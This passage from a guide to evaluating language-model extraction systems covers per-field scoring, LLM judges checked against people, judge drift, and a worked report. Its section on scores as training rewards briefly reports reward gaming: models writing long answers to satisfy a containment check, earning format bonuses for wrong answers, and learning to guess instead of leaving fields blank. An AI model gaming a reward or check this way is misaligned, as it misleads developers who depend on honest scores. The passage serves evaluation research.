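A system's lead is the best sign of ability when it holds under scores with different weaknesses. Averaged over seven datasets, the *Cognition on Graph* system came first on exact match, token F1 and the judge's scores, although its lead over ToG-2 varied from 4.5 to 12.3 points. ToG-2 came second on exact match and F1, but IRCoT was 0.2 points ahead of it on the judge's scores.

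## Choosing scores for an extraction task

Exact match gives a wrong value and a blank the same score, 0, although they rarely cost the same. Suppose that a clerk spends £2 worth of time filling in a missing closing date, and that a wrong date costs a bidder £100 on average because nobody notices it. Two invented models read 100 tender notices:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Exact match | Cost |
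|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 94 | 6 | 0 | 94% | £600 |
| Y | 88 | 1 | 11 | 88% | £122 |

X scores better but costs about five times as much. A model that is right with probability p should fill in the date only when the expected cost of an error, (1 − p) × £100, is below the £2 cost of a blank, which means p must be above 98%. In general, if a blank costs b and a wrong value costs w, the threshold is 1 − b/w. Few evaluators know these costs exactly, but rough estimates are enough to decide whether to report wrong values and blanks in separate columns.

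If a program reads the output, the evaluator should apply that program's parser and conversions before scoring. Output C, with its ISO date, is then correct only if the program converts dates.

### One test per field

Ferguson and colleagues put the choice of test into the schema itself. Each field carries an annotation that names its test, and the scoring program follows the annotations as it works through the record. A sketch for the tender record could look like this:

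```
"buyer":          {"type": "string", "evaluation_config": "string_semantic"},
"contract_value": {"type": "number", "evaluation_config": "number_tolerance"},
"closing_date":   {"type": "string", "evaluation_config": "string_exact"}
```

Anyone who reads the schema can then see which rule applied to which field. The framework comes with eight presets:

| Kind of field | Test | Preset |
|---|---|---|
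| identifier or code | same string | string_exact |
| count | same number | number_exact |
| yes/no | same value | boolean_exact |
| amount | within 0.1% | number_tolerance |
| category from a fixed list | same string, ignoring case | string_case_insensitive |
| text with possible typing errors | similarity of at least 0.8 | string_fuzzy |
| name or free text | same meaning, according to a language model | string_semantic |
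| list of objects | a language model pairs the items, then F1 | array_llm |

Identifiers need the strictest test because a nearly correct identifier refers to something else. The fuzzy test counts the characters that have to change, so it would accept tender number "LDS-2026-0418" for "LDS-2026-0417", since only one of the 13 characters differs.

None of the presets is for dates. The fuzzy one accepts a wrong month in a ten-character date, as Tenckhoff and colleagues' rule did, but rejects the same error when the month is written out, because "14 May 2026" has a similarity of only 0.77 to "14 March 2026". The simplest solution is to require ISO dates in both the schema and the references and then use exact match.

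For amounts, a tolerance of 0.1% rejects the answer "1.2 million" when the annotation is 1,234,567, because the answer is 2.8% too low. Whether it should be rejected depends on whether the annotators copied rounded figures from the text.

Evaluators can check names against a list of aliases first and send them to a judge only if no alias matches. They can give the judge extra instructions for a field, for instance to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent. A looser string test is riskier. For the German prospectuses, Hamotskyi and colleagues tried a fuzzy measure that ignores word order, with a threshold of 80%. It scores 100% whenever one string contains all the words of the other, so "eligible" fully matches "not eligible". They also tried a language model as judge, with separate instructions for every field.

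Some category fields allow several labels. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) scores these with the Jaccard index J, the number of items shared by the answer and the annotation divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. J is stricter than F1, since F1 = 2J / (1 + J). Each label should count as one item, so that "United Kingdom" gets 0 on both scores against "United States". If the script splits labels at spaces, the same pair gets a J of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

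### Three scores in one study

Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, also chose a score for each field. They collected 3,087 reports on failures at the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, labelled 460 by hand, and had six models extract up to ten fields. They used exact match for names, times and single categories. They used BERTScore for descriptions of symptoms and causes. BERTScore uses a language model's numerical representations of words to match each word with the most similar word in the other text. They used token-overlap F1 for the symptom category, which can have several labels, such as "DELAY".

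Token-overlap F1 is sound for that field only if every label is a single word that occurs in no other label. It then equals F1 over labels, and an answer that gives only one of two correct labels scores 0.667. If the labels include "high latency" and "high error rate", answering with the wrong one scores 0.4 because both contain "high". Missing spaces also cause errors, since SQuAD normalization turns "DELAY,ERROR" into the single token "delayerror", which scores 0 against "DELAY, ERROR". Comparing sets of whole labels gives the same result when token-overlap F1 is sound and the right result in these other cases, so there is no reason to prefer the token version.

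The field's scores also depend on the prompt. With GPT-3.5 on the Amazon reports, the three prompts that defined the categories scored 88.5 to 90.0. The two prompts with neither definitions nor examples scored below 10, presumably because the model made up its own labels. Exact match for locations rose from 48.0% to 96.7% when the full prompt also included two examples. In one of these, the report mentions both "Ireland" and "EU-WEST-1", and the reference answer is "Ireland". Without the examples, the model may have found the right place but given it the other name.

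BERTScore barely separated the six prompts, which all scored between 81.6 and 93.8. It measures how similar two texts are, so a score of 84 doesn't mean that 84% of the descriptions were right.

Chu and colleagues then averaged the eight field scores into an overall accuracy, which was 79.23% for the best prompt. That figure results only if BERTScore is averaged in as 0.929 and the other seven scores as percentages. With all eight on the same scale, the average is 90.73%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the six prompts, but readers could not have found the error from the overall figure alone.

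### Prompting a judge

A language model used as a judge needs at least the extracted value, the reference, a description of the field and a fixed set of verdicts. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues gave their judge exactly these. Its verdicts were "Correct", "Partially Correct", "Incorrect", nothing extracted, and a value extracted where the expert had recorded none. The last verdict separates invented values from wrong ones. Tan and colleagues use four verdicts: an exact match, too much detail, too little detail, and no match. With these verdicts, an evaluator can decide later whether extra detail counts as an error, without running the judge again.

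Hamotskyi and colleagues told the judge to ignore scanning errors, formatting, language and the difference between singular and plural. They also asked it for reasons, which helped them improve the instructions.

A judge should see one value at a time. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts. They found that a judge that sees a whole list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible. Their script therefore first pairs the items, using shared words and an optimal assignment, and the judge then rules on each pair. Unpaired items count as wrong. This also saves money, because two lists of ten items need at most 10 calls, instead of the 100 needed to judge every possible pair.

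### Checking a judge against people

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on measuring the uncertainty of generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic methods to judge which answers were right, and only 14 of the 61 checked the results against human judgments.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with human grades on 3,313 list items from three models. The judge agreed with people on 92.8% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Most of the items were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on roughly three quarters of them. A simple rule that accepted an item if its word-overlap score reached 0.5 agreed on 89.3%. The judge disagreed with people about a third less often than the rule did, a modest gain, probably because short names and dates leave little room for paraphrase.

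Two other studies used judges on harder cases. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which covers extracting dataset descriptions from machine-learning papers, uses rules for structured fields and a judge with a three-point scale for long text. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks the fields of references that AI agents write.

| Study | Sample | Judge and people agree | People agree with each other | Judge's usual error |
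|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | 3,313 list items | 92.8% | – | too strict |
| Tan and colleagues | 100 pairs of records | 85% | 93.0% | – |
| *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* | 521 fields | 80.4% | – | too strict |
| *CroissantMiner* | about 200 long texts | 71.5% | 72.0% | too lenient |

In the last row, the judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, even though that row looks worst. The direction of the errors also differs, so an evaluator can't assume that judges are generally lenient. In *CroissantMiner*, the judge was more lenient than people in 45 of 57 disagreements.

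A hand-checked sample also allows a correction. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and r the share of right answers that it rejects. If it accepts a share a of all answers, the share that is really right is

(a − f) / (1 − r − f)

With f = 10%, r = 5% and a = 78%, this gives 0.68/0.85, or 80% correct. The error rates f and r have to be measured on the system under test. If another system's wordier answers raise f to 20%, the same 78% score means that only 77% of its answers are correct.

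### Cost and drift

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran the same judge five times on the answers of three models. The average scores changed by less than 0.2 points, but between 10% and 14% of the individual answers changed score at least once. Replacing the judge had a larger effect. Four judges gave Claude Opus 4.6 scores between 34.5 and 36.2, a range of 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.5 points between the two best models in the main results. Rankings avoid this effect only if the same judge scores every system.

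The differences can be larger with graded scales. In *MatrAIx* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude used identical prompts to score the same 1,000 extractions of facts about people. On average, Claude scored the validity of the claims 0.50 points higher and coverage 0.43 points lower. A team that changed judges between two versions of its system could mistake either difference for a change in quality.

Such a change can also happen unnoticed. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, reached some of their models through a hospital gateway that didn't report the model version. An evaluator can avoid this by using an open-weight judge and keeping its files. Otherwise, the evaluator can store a few hundred judged answers and have the judge score them again from time to time to check for changes.

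String scores have none of these problems, and a reader can trace each score to a rule. A judge is worth using where correct answers can be worded in many ways, but other answers don't need one. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, string checks settled 94.1% of some 59,000 fields, leaving about 3,500 for the judge. Scoring only the fields settled by string checks did not change the models' ranking.

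For most extraction tasks, it works well to compare strings first and send only the answers that fail to the judge. The string comparison has to be strict, because answers that pass it never reach the judge.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| one headline number | systems change places when a weight changes | report format and each field separately |
| valid-only score presented as the overall score | the score rises while fewer outputs parse | give the gated score and the number of valid outputs too |
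| normalisation adjusted after seeing the errors | the score drops on new documents | adjust on separate documents, then freeze the rules |
| token-overlap F1 on codes and dates | F1 is far above exact match, but the values are wrong | compare as strings or dates |
| a metric name without its definition | nobody can reproduce the score | publish the formula and the script |
| systems prompted for different answer lengths | F1 differs, but token recall doesn't | use the same answer instructions for all systems |
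| a score used as a training reward | the reward rises, but other scores don't | evaluate with a different score on new documents |

The valid-only mistake can be enormous, as the 72.9% and 4.6% of Ferguson and colleagues showed.

Normalisation rules, alias lists and judge instructions should be settled on separate examples from those used for the final scores, because each change made after seeing the errors looks reasonable. The hospital study did this. A doctor revised the instructions for ten yes/no questions until GPT-4o answered all of them correctly for ten patients. The team then froze the instructions and tested 12 models on the notes of 100 other patients. Seven of the models did about as well as the individual clinicians, who were right 96.2% of the time. Testing GPT-4o on only the first ten patients would have given an accuracy of 100%.

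Papers often leave even simple metrics undefined. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) computes F1 over sets of words and keeps articles. "Leeds Leeds Leeds" therefore scores 1 against "Leeds", where counting repeated words would give 0.5, and "the City of Leeds" scores 0.857 against "City of Leeds", where removing articles would give 1. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that training with an exact-match reward made a model write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Extra words can't help if the whole string has to match, so the reward probably checked only whether the output contained the right answer.

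### Scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, each answer's score serves as its reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Exact match and token-overlap F1 are popular rewards because a script can compute them millions of times. The available comparisons of these rewards have conflicting results, and they come from models that search Wikipedia to answer questions, not from extraction.

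Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that plain F1 did worse than exact match. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found the opposite with a much smaller model. The table shows the exact match on seven sets of test questions after training with each reward:

| Model | Exact match as reward | F1 as reward | F1 with an addition |
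|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Xu and colleagues) | 42.2% | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Xu and colleagues) | 29.7% | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Jayadas and colleagues) | 27.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

With F1 as the reward, the models of Xu and colleagues sometimes stopped giving answers. A missing answer earned 0, the same as a wrong one, so the reward did nothing to prevent this. Xu and colleagues added a penalty of 0.1 for not searching and another 0.1 for not answering, which stopped the collapse. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also compared rewards with a 7-billion-parameter model and found F1 best and exact match worst, so model size doesn't explain the disagreement.

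Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gives a weak model too little to learn from. Their training method compares five attempts at each question and reinforces those above the group's average. If all five are wrong, exact match scores them all 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. F1 can still score near misses above worse answers. They didn't record the spread of rewards within the groups, so this explanation remains untested. Exact match came last in all three of their repetitions only when they compared the runs at the same early stage of training. That result would happen by chance once in 27 times.

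One of the three versions of the reward added 0.1 to F1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. In one repetition, this version earned the highest training reward but had the lowest share of exact matches during training, 20.5% against 21.6% and 21.9%. The reward rose partly because the model received the 0.1 for wrong answers in the right format.

As a reward for extraction, F1 gives a closing date with the wrong month a score of 0.667. Unless the training data include records with empty fields, exact match teaches a model to guess, because a blank field never scores. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B originally declined to answer 47% of questions whose evidence had been deleted, but only 3% to 14% after at most 100 steps of training with exact match. A team that trains an extraction model this way should include documents where the right answer is null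 and subtract points for invented values.

### A minimal report

Suppose a team tests a model on 200 tender notices, with the four fields from the fuller tender record. The numbers are invented. Of the 200 outputs, 190 parse and fit the schema, so format accuracy is 95.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.0% to 97.3%. The team chose the tests before it saw any output:

| Field | Test | Right | Gated | Valid-only | 95% interval (gated) |
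|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contact.email | exact match, ignoring case | 186 | 93.0% | 97.9% | 88.6–95.8% |
| contract_value | within 0.1% | 182 | 91.0% | 95.8% | 86.2–94.2% |
| closing_date | exact match, ISO date | 180 | 90.0% | 94.7% | 85.1–93.4% |
| buyer | exact match, SQuAD normalisation | 152 | 76.0% | 80.0% | 69.6–81.4% |
| buyer | accepted by a person | 179 | 89.5% | 94.2% | 84.5–93.0% |
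| all four fields | as above, buyer accepted by a person | 163 | 81.5% | 85.8% | 75.5–86.3% |

Token-overlap F1 makes sense only for the buyer field, where it is 0.90 for the valid outputs and 0.855 gated. The 38 valid outputs that failed exact match on this field therefore had an average F1 of 0.50, which suggests that many were near misses.

A person read all 38 answers that failed exact match and accepted 27, for example "Leeds City Council" for "City of Leeds". With more failures, a random sample would be enough. The person also read 50 of the 152 exact matches, in case normalisation had let a wrong name through, and found no errors, though the error rate could still be as high as 7%.

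The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For k right answers out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used the same method on 481 of their reference answers and found 8 errors, or 1.7%, with an interval from 0.8% to 3.2%. The formula needs independent yes/no results, so n has to be the 200 notices, not the 800 fields. One badly scanned notice can cause errors in all four of its fields. For an average such as F1, the team can draw 200 notices at random with replacement a few thousand times, compute the average for each draw, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages.

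The closing date needs one more line because its errors cost the most. Of the ten valid outputs without the right date, three had a blank and seven had a wrong date. Wrong dates therefore occurred in 3.5% of all notices (interval 1.7% to 7.0%). At the costs assumed earlier, the seven wrong dates cost £700, while the three blanks and the ten rejected outputs together cost £26.

If the team compares this model with another on the same notices, only the notices where exactly one model is right help show which is better. If the new model gets 12 dates right that the old one got wrong, and the old one gets 4 right that the new one got wrong, the new model is four points ahead on 200 notices. If the two were equally good, each of these 16 notices would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur in 7.7% of cases, so the lead could still be luck.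 Chen, Maddali and colleagues compared their models with a test of this kind, the McNemar test, and made it stricter because they had 78 pairs to compare.
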